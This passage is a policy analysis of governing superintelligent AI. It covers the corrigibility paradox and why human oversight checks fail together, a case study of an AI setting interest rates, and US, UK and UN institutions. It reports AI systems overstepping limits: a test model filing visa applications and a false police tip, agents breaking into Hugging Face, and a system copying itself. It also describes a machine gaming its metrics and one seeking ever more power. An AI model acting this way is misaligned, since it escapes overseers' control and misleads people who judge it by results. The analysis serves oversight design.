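Relying on one machine creates a single point of failure, and using several that check one another would reduce the danger. Redesign could also address the tendency of a machine's remit to grow. Legislatures may give it more work because it has done well so far, which calls for a constitution that is hard to amend. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards, so crisis rules need to be agreed beforehand. Many problems also cross the boundary of any remit, so a machine that manages water will soon face decisions about farming. An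 independent body is needed to decide where the remit ends.

Corrigibility depends on engineers, who face the paradox that a corrigible superintelligence must accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it wants to, but making it want to is the alignment problem again. Engineers might instead build limits that no amount of intelligence can defeat, but nobody has shown how to do this for so capable a system. A machine too weak to escape its limits would not be a superintelligence. Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would decide for itself that human trust is worth keeping. Without a solution to this paradox, the other five dimensions hardly matter.

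The failures that need new theory are those of legitimacy and non-domination. If a machine's reasoning is merely hidden, better tools might reveal it, just as the makers of COMPAS could have disclosed how it worked. But if people could not follow the reasoning even with full access, no tool would give them public reasons to assess. The usual republican remedy for domination, reforming the institution, does little good when the domination comes from the gap in ability between machines and people.

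A machine's reasoning may also be open and comprehensible but too long for one person to read. Suppose a machine justifies a decision in ten million pages, each of which an educated person could follow. At 200 pages a day, one reader would need 137 years. Ten thousand readers could finish in five days, although they would still have to combine their conclusions. Institutions are good at dividing up such work, so a government should find out whether a machine's reasoning is beyond human understanding or only too long for one reader.

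### Why the checks fail together

If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and replace her if her answers are poor, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. When a machine is far more capable than its overseers, they lack the ability they need to understand its explanations, judge its answers and decide when to impose a penalty. Rost finds the same pattern across legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, because people cannot endorse, judge or contest what they cannot evaluate.

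Checks that all depend on the same ability can be much riskier than independent ones. If three independent checks each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases (0.1³). If all three depend on someone understanding the machine, and nobody does in 10% of cases, they fail together in 10% of cases, a hundred times as often. A fourth check of the same kind would not help. Planners should look for limits that work even if nobody understands the machine, such as an expiry date on its authority or a cap on the size of any one action.

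Some of this result is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once it degrades the mechanisms that hold human institutions in check, so those mechanisms are bound to fail when the gap is radical. He answers the charge of circularity by noting that his framework gives varied results for human institutions. That shows it can distinguish between them, but not that any superintelligent authority could pass. The framework is more useful for diagnosing which checks fail and which of those could be repaired. Whether the gap is radical for a particular machine doing a particular job remains a question of fact.

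### What might take the place of understanding

Citizens already obey institutions whose reasoning they cannot follow. Few people with a mortgage could explain their central bank's economic models, so they rely on others who can, including the legislature's economists and the bank's academic critics. Courts can likewise supervise the guardians of small children or adults with severe dementia, who plainly cannot match their guardians' abilities. A society needs independent people who can evaluate whoever is in charge, but not every citizen has to be one of them. The assumption that rulers and ruled have comparable abilities is therefore less demanding than it first appears, but it could still fail if a superintelligent ruler surpassed the experts as well.

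People can sometimes judge a machine by its track record without understanding how it works. A beginner can confirm that a chess program is stronger than she is without understanding its moves, because the rules determine who won and she can play again immediately. Track records are harder to use in government, where there are fewer decisions, results take years, and people disagree about what counts as success. Rost adds that a very capable machine might influence the measures used to judge it. For example, a system judged on hospital waiting times could shorten waiting lists by making them harder to join.

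Rival machines could also help people judge what a machine tells them. To protect people from a super-persuader, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. If a government consults two systems that each give bad advice 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But systems that learned from similar data will probably make similar mistakes. If the second system shares four-fifths of the first's errors, both are wrong in 4% of cases. When the systems disagree, a person who understands neither still has to choose between them. Rost examines only a single machine and accepts that several might do better on resilience and non-domination.

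Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that secrecy makes government illegitimate only because it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public, and an algorithm may not be the kind of thing that can have such duties. If so, the standards for human rulers would apply to it with less force, and critics would need other grounds for calling its rule illegitimate. But a legislature that gives an algorithm power still has duties, and citizens can demand that the legislature justify its choice.

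### An AI system that advises on interest rates

A hypothetical central bank has a committee that meets eight times a year to keep inflation near 2%. An AI system recommends an interest rate before each meeting, and the members vote.

This arrangement passes all six tests on paper. Committee members give the public their own reasons, as Wisconsin's judges must, and the governor answers to legislators who can replace her. The committee can ignore the system, which has no power over anyone's mortgage. The system handles only one number, and the bank's economists could manage without it immediately.

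The committee may stop making its own decisions, because a member who rejects the system's advice and turns out to be wrong will face harder questions than one who followed it. If the committee accepts every recommendation for five years, the system has authority in practice, even though no law has changed. By then, the economists who could have disagreed with it may have left. Resilience can also weaken, because commercial banks that use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

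One easy safeguard is to have each member of the central bank's rate-setting committee write down an interest rate before seeing the machine's, and to publish both later. This keeps the members in practice and shows how often the machine changes their minds. It also produces evidence about whose judgement is better, which a legislature would want before giving the machine more authority.

### The same system with binding power

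Now suppose the legislature lets the system set the rate itself. The best argument for its legitimacy is Raz's, that people do better by following it. Imagine the human committee kept inflation close to target in 60% of years and the machine manages 80%. After ten years the machine has eight successes, but a system no better than the committee would do at least that well by luck about 17% of the time. After 30 years and 24 successes, that chance falls to about 2%, which is fairly convincing. But developers would have replaced the system many times by then, so most of the record would belong to its predecessors. Thirty calm years would also be little evidence of how it would handle a banking crisis.

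Accountability gets weaker because the officials who chose the system can testify about why they trusted it, but perhaps not why it raised the rate to 4%. They could replace it with another developer's model, as legislators replace a governor, if they had a way to know the new one was better.

A law could allow the legislature to suspend the system by a simple majority, without having to prove it wrong. Legislators might never use that power if they expected the markets to panic and the committee was out of practice. The committee could therefore set the rate without the system at two of its eight meetings each year, to stay in practice and get the markets used to it.

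Non-domination is harder to secure. A rise of one percentage point costs a household with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage about £2,000 a year in interest. The household couldn't overrule a human committee either, but legislators who understood the committee's work could change its mandate on the household's behalf. A cap on rate changes can provide some of that protection. If the system may move the rate by only a quarter of a point per meeting without human approval, it can change the rate by at most two points a year on its own. The cap limits the machine's capacity to interfere, which is central to Pettit's definition, and people can enforce it without understanding the machine. Even with the cap, borrowers have less say than they had under a human committee.

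To protect subsidiarity, the law has to anticipate reasonable requests for more power. The system might show that inflation would be steadier if it also set banks' capital requirements, and later the government's borrowing. If it requested one new power every year and each request had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding within ten years would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Requiring a two-thirds majority in two successive legislatures for any extension would lower those odds.

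The human committee should be ready to take over at the next meeting if the system fails, and a second system from a different developer should run alongside the first. The risk also depends on which models neighbouring countries use, because if twenty central banks gave binding power to the same model, one mistake would affect twenty economies at once.

Interest rates are among the easier decisions to hand over to a machine, since the target is public and the committee can reverse a mistake at its next meeting. Rost suggests that any machine with authority should work only in areas where people can judge it by results. But a committee that meets every six weeks has time to read a machine's advice and vote on it, so giving the machine binding power would add little. The case for binding power is stronger where people are too slow to act, for example when an attack could bring down the electricity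 grid in seconds. The legislature would then have to set the limits in advance, including what the machine may disconnect and how soon a person must approve or reverse the disconnection.

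## Assigning responsibility to institutions

Each part of a plan needs a person or institution responsible for it. If a legislature lets a machine disconnect parts of the grid, someone has to check afterwards that the machine stayed within its limits. Someone also has to measure whether a trigger has been reached, a lead body has to run the response plan, and someone has to collect the money from any claim on AI profits. Governments have mostly given parts of this work to several offices, so a planner has to find out whether anyone is responsible for all of it.

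### What an owner needs

An institution that owns the task needs six things:

1. a mandate that covers machines surpassing people, and not only the AI already in use
2. information from developers, including what they would rather keep to themselves
3. legal power to make a developer or a data centre do something
4. money and staff
5. continuity, so that the work survives an election
6. a duty to report in public by a fixed date, so that people notice if nothing has happened

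Governments often give an office a responsibility without enough staff to carry it out, a gap that an organisation chart may not show. In 2022 a Pentagon office was assigned to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, citing a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

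### Calling it superintelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it includes spam filters.

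Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump complained on social media that day that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial", and promised that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make his replacement term mandatory. The renaming is partly meant to improve the technology's image. In one poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

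Planners can no longer take the word "superintelligence" as evidence that anyone in Washington has thought about machines surpassing people. An agency's "SI strategy" may be about a chatbot that answers questions on parking permits. One test is to replace "SI" with "software" throughout the document and see whether any instruction stops making sense. In a real plan for superintelligence, many would, because the plan has to deal with systems that officials cannot understand or cannot switch off. The September order, which contains no aim, trigger or new power over developers, would read much the same.

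A bill introduced the same month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bases its definition on what a system can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and carrying on when a human tries to shut the system down. This definition is much closer to what worries people, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so whether it covers existing systems depends on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

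### A pledge that is "morally binding"

On the day of the order, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is supposed to assess risks, monitor its own models' abilities and behaviour, and let outsiders review its work. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

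The accord gives journalists and legislators a written standard to hold the companies to. But Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the data centres, are not among the six signatories. Voluntary promises can also lapse. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Executives can leave as well. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. A legal duty would have applied to the company whoever was running it.

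### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four have demanding jobs besides the task force. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Hindustan Times adds that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

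*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force first met officially on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day deadline for its report to Trump, which is therefore due around 12 February 2027. According to press accounts of the charter, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The force also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

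That last phrase is the closest the published agenda comes to mentioning loss of control. The reported topics do not include income or political leverage, so the force could finish everything on its list without addressing gradual disempowerment. According to the White House, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

Democrats have criticised the force for lacking authority. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody knew what authority the new role would have or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

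Clayton, a former SEC chair, expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and cites how the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed risk models with the financial industry. But bank supervisors can demand a bank's books and punish it for what they find, and banks know this when they talk to them. Even with these powers, regulators relied too much on banks' own estimates of risk before the 2008 crisis. The force would have no such powers, so it would depend even more on what companies choose to tell it.

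The force also has two jobs that can conflict. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports that Trump asked it to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans, and that three days after November's midterm elections he said he was "100% in favor" of super intelligence. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it had put promotion first.

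### A reporting duty without a penalty

The force received its first case before it had met. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. A model had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Officials had not processed any of the applications, and nobody had hacked the department. The force responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

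Officials had called reporting such incidents compulsory, but the statement set out no penalty for a company that stays silent. Six days later the force adopted a charter that, according to media reports, proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report them, so the duty apparently did not exist yet.

Most of the delay in this case came before Anthropic noticed the incidents. The company discovered them in late September, more than four months after the first application, and told the State Department one to three weeks later. Michael is now building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The system would have shortened only the delay in telling the government, unless it also made companies search their records.

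Unlike Clayton's force, the Justice Department can take a company to court. On 5 November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes six functions, including organising criminal and civil enforcement, preventing conflicts between investigations, and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. Prosecutors can do a good deal about fraud or espionage that uses AI, but much less when no criminal is behind a system's actions, and they usually act after the harm has happened.

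### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. From January, committee chairs will be able to summon executives and demand documents, so Congress may soon obtain information that the force can only request.

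Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Congress has not settled which of its own bodies is responsible for the subject either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen.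 A caucus is informal and cannot issue subpoenas, so its members will depend on their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

The bills in circulation would give the job to quite different people:

| Proposal | Who would be responsible | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
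| SAFE AI Act | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Lead the testing and verification of models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Make safety rules and review models |
| Senator Markey's bill | A new investigative board | Investigate cyberattacks driven by AI |

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the last of these, which would also cover oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support so far, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan is reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without the Republican who introduced it.

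If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two cabinet secretaries would have overlapping powers over the same model. The overlap could provide a second legal route if the first failed. It could also leave each secretary waiting for the other to act, so one of them needs to have the lead.

The superintelligence ban goes furthest. It would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that level, so the pause would affect every leading developer. It would also give companies a strong reason to get the new department working quickly, and supporters of the pause a reason to move slowly.

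Other bills would cover workers. Warner wants a National Workforce Transition Fund for retraining and grants to employers who keep their staff, and Senator Mike Rounds has proposed a commission to identify what Congress could do for workers as AI changes the job market. Nobody would be responsible for checking whether the safety and economic measures fit together.

### The Pentagon's futures committee

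On paper, one American body's mandate covers machines that surpass people. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to consider systems more advanced than today's, including AGI. The committee appears to be due by 1 April 2026 and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, though anyone relying on these dates should check them against the act.

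If the committee reports on time, Congress will receive its findings about two weeks before Clayton's force is due to finish. Legislators could then compare what the military expects with what the White House proposes to do. They should first ask whether the committee has met and who works for it, given what happened to the Pentagon's oversight office. The committee's mandate is also limited to defence, so it could prepare the armed forces very well for AGI without producing anything useful to a ministry of labour.

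### Britain and Canada

In Britain, several capable offices each handle part of the job. The AI Security Institute, part of the technology department, tests models and can tell ministers what those models can do. The Government Office for Science writes the scenarios and advises departments on using them. The Cabinet Office runs the risk register and COBR, and oversees the National Capabilities Assessment.

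If the memo about a system that tried to copy itself reached London tonight, the institute would understand it and the Cabinet Office could call a meeting, but ministers would have no specific power to halt the workload. It is also unclear who would chair the response after the first night. Treating AI as a chronic risk works well enough for cyber attacks, which already have a lead department, but it leaves no one clearly responsible for a runaway system.

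The same gap weakens the capabilities assessment, which needs a scenario to test against. A lead department for loss of control would write that scenario. The assessment would then show which capabilities were missing, and a minister would have to explain why. The prime minister would need to name the department, but doing so would cost very little.

Canada has had a minister for artificial intelligence and digital innovation since 2025, so the public knows which official to ask about AI. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run the Ottawa workshop on superintelligence and other AI futures. This brought the subject close to the centre of government, but a workshop gives nobody a duty to act. Like Clayton's force, a minister whose title includes innovation may also have to promote the industry he is supposed to restrain.

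### Bodies above the state

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence on non-military uses of AI. It does not prescribe policy, and it has no power to inspect models or issue orders. It can tell small countries what scientists think, so that they don't have to rely on an American or Chinese company for that information.

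Jerome Glenn, a futurist who heads the Millennium Project, a think tank, wants international bodies built specifically for AGI. He chaired an expert panel for a council of former General Assembly presidents, which in May 2025 proposed:

- a global observatory to follow progress towards AGI and give early warning
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
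- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency

The Assembly included none of these in what it set up three months later. The observatory would be the easiest to start, since researchers could begin with published results, but its warnings would come late unless developers gave it access to unreleased models. Certification depends on tests that work, and METR's trouble with a model that cheated suggests that certifiers often couldn't give a clear answer.

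A framework convention is a treaty in which countries agree on general aims and leave binding limits to later protocols. The climate convention dates from 1992, and its first binding limits, set in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. At that pace, an AGI convention signed in 2027 would have its first binding limits in 2040. Supporters can reply that countries move faster when they are frightened, and that a text agreed early would already be in place when countries were ready to act.

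The American government opposes the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Two days later, Washington announced talks with Beijing and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). Players in RAND's crisis games repeatedly wished for such a channel. If officials on both sides staff and test the channel, it could do more in an emergency than a large UN body, but it gives the rest of the world no say.

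### How the bodies compare

The ratings below are judgements based on each body's published role. The ratings in the two rows for American bills apply if Congress passes the bills unchanged.

| Body | Mandate | Information | Legal power | Money and staff | Continuity | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Partial: AI risks in general | Demands reports, with no stated penalty | None of its own | No published budget | Weak, since a president can end it | Once, to the president |
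| Justice Department task force | Crime and misuse | Through investigations | Strong | Draws on existing staff | Weak | None among its six functions |
| Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Incident reports and audits | Strong | Depends on Congress | Strong | Uncertain |
| Department of AI, under the proposed ban | Includes superintelligence | Model reviews | Strong | Has to start from nothing | Strong | Uncertain |
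| Pentagon futures committee | Includes AGI, for defence only | Depends on military contracts and goodwill | None over companies | Unknown | Temporary | To Congress |
| Cabinet Office (UK) | All emergencies, with AI as a chronic risk | Little of its own | General emergency powers | Established | Strong | Publishes the register |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Risks from advanced AI | Good, but voluntary | None | Established | Moderate, with no law behind it | Publishes research by choice |
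| UN scientific panel | AI outside the military | Published evidence | None | Small | Moderate | Regular |

No body in the table has all six. The bodies that know most about advanced models have the least power over them, and most of the strongest powers are only proposed in bills. Britain could come close by combining two of the table's rows, which would require Parliament to give the institute a right to information and ministers a power to act on its findings.

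### A new body, or the ones that exist?

The main argument for using existing bodies is that they can act sooner. They already have staff, budgets and legal powers, and they have managed other emergencies together. In June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days for a joint task on deploying the most advanced models securely, which is too little time to set up a new department. A new agency would also have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more, and the Pentagon's seven empty posts show that creating an office doesn't ensure it can do its work. In Chatham House's case studies, reform after a crisis worked best where countries could build on institutions they already had.

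Supporters of a new body can answer that existing agencies have other priorities and ties to industry. The Commerce Department, which would hold the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, also promotes American business. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. According to the New York Times, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and it may well have. People would have less reason to question an independent agency's impartiality, though a rich industry would certainly try to influence that agency too.

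The other argument for a new body is that emergency bodies are poorly suited to monitoring gradual change. COBR can meet at short notice about an escaped model, but it will not meet every month for ten years to review how many benefit decisions an official can still check. Existing departments would each see only a small, sensible change in their own area.

Loss of control may need a different institution from loss of livelihoods and political leverage. Speed matters most for loss of control, so a government should give a named minister in an existing department the power to halt an AI workload, and require a technical institute to advise that minister within hours. With livelihoods and political leverage, the danger is that nobody notices the loss, so a small independent commission would do better. Its members' terms should outlast a parliament, and it should publish the same few measurements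 every year. The government should have to respond to it in writing within a fixed time, such as 60 days.
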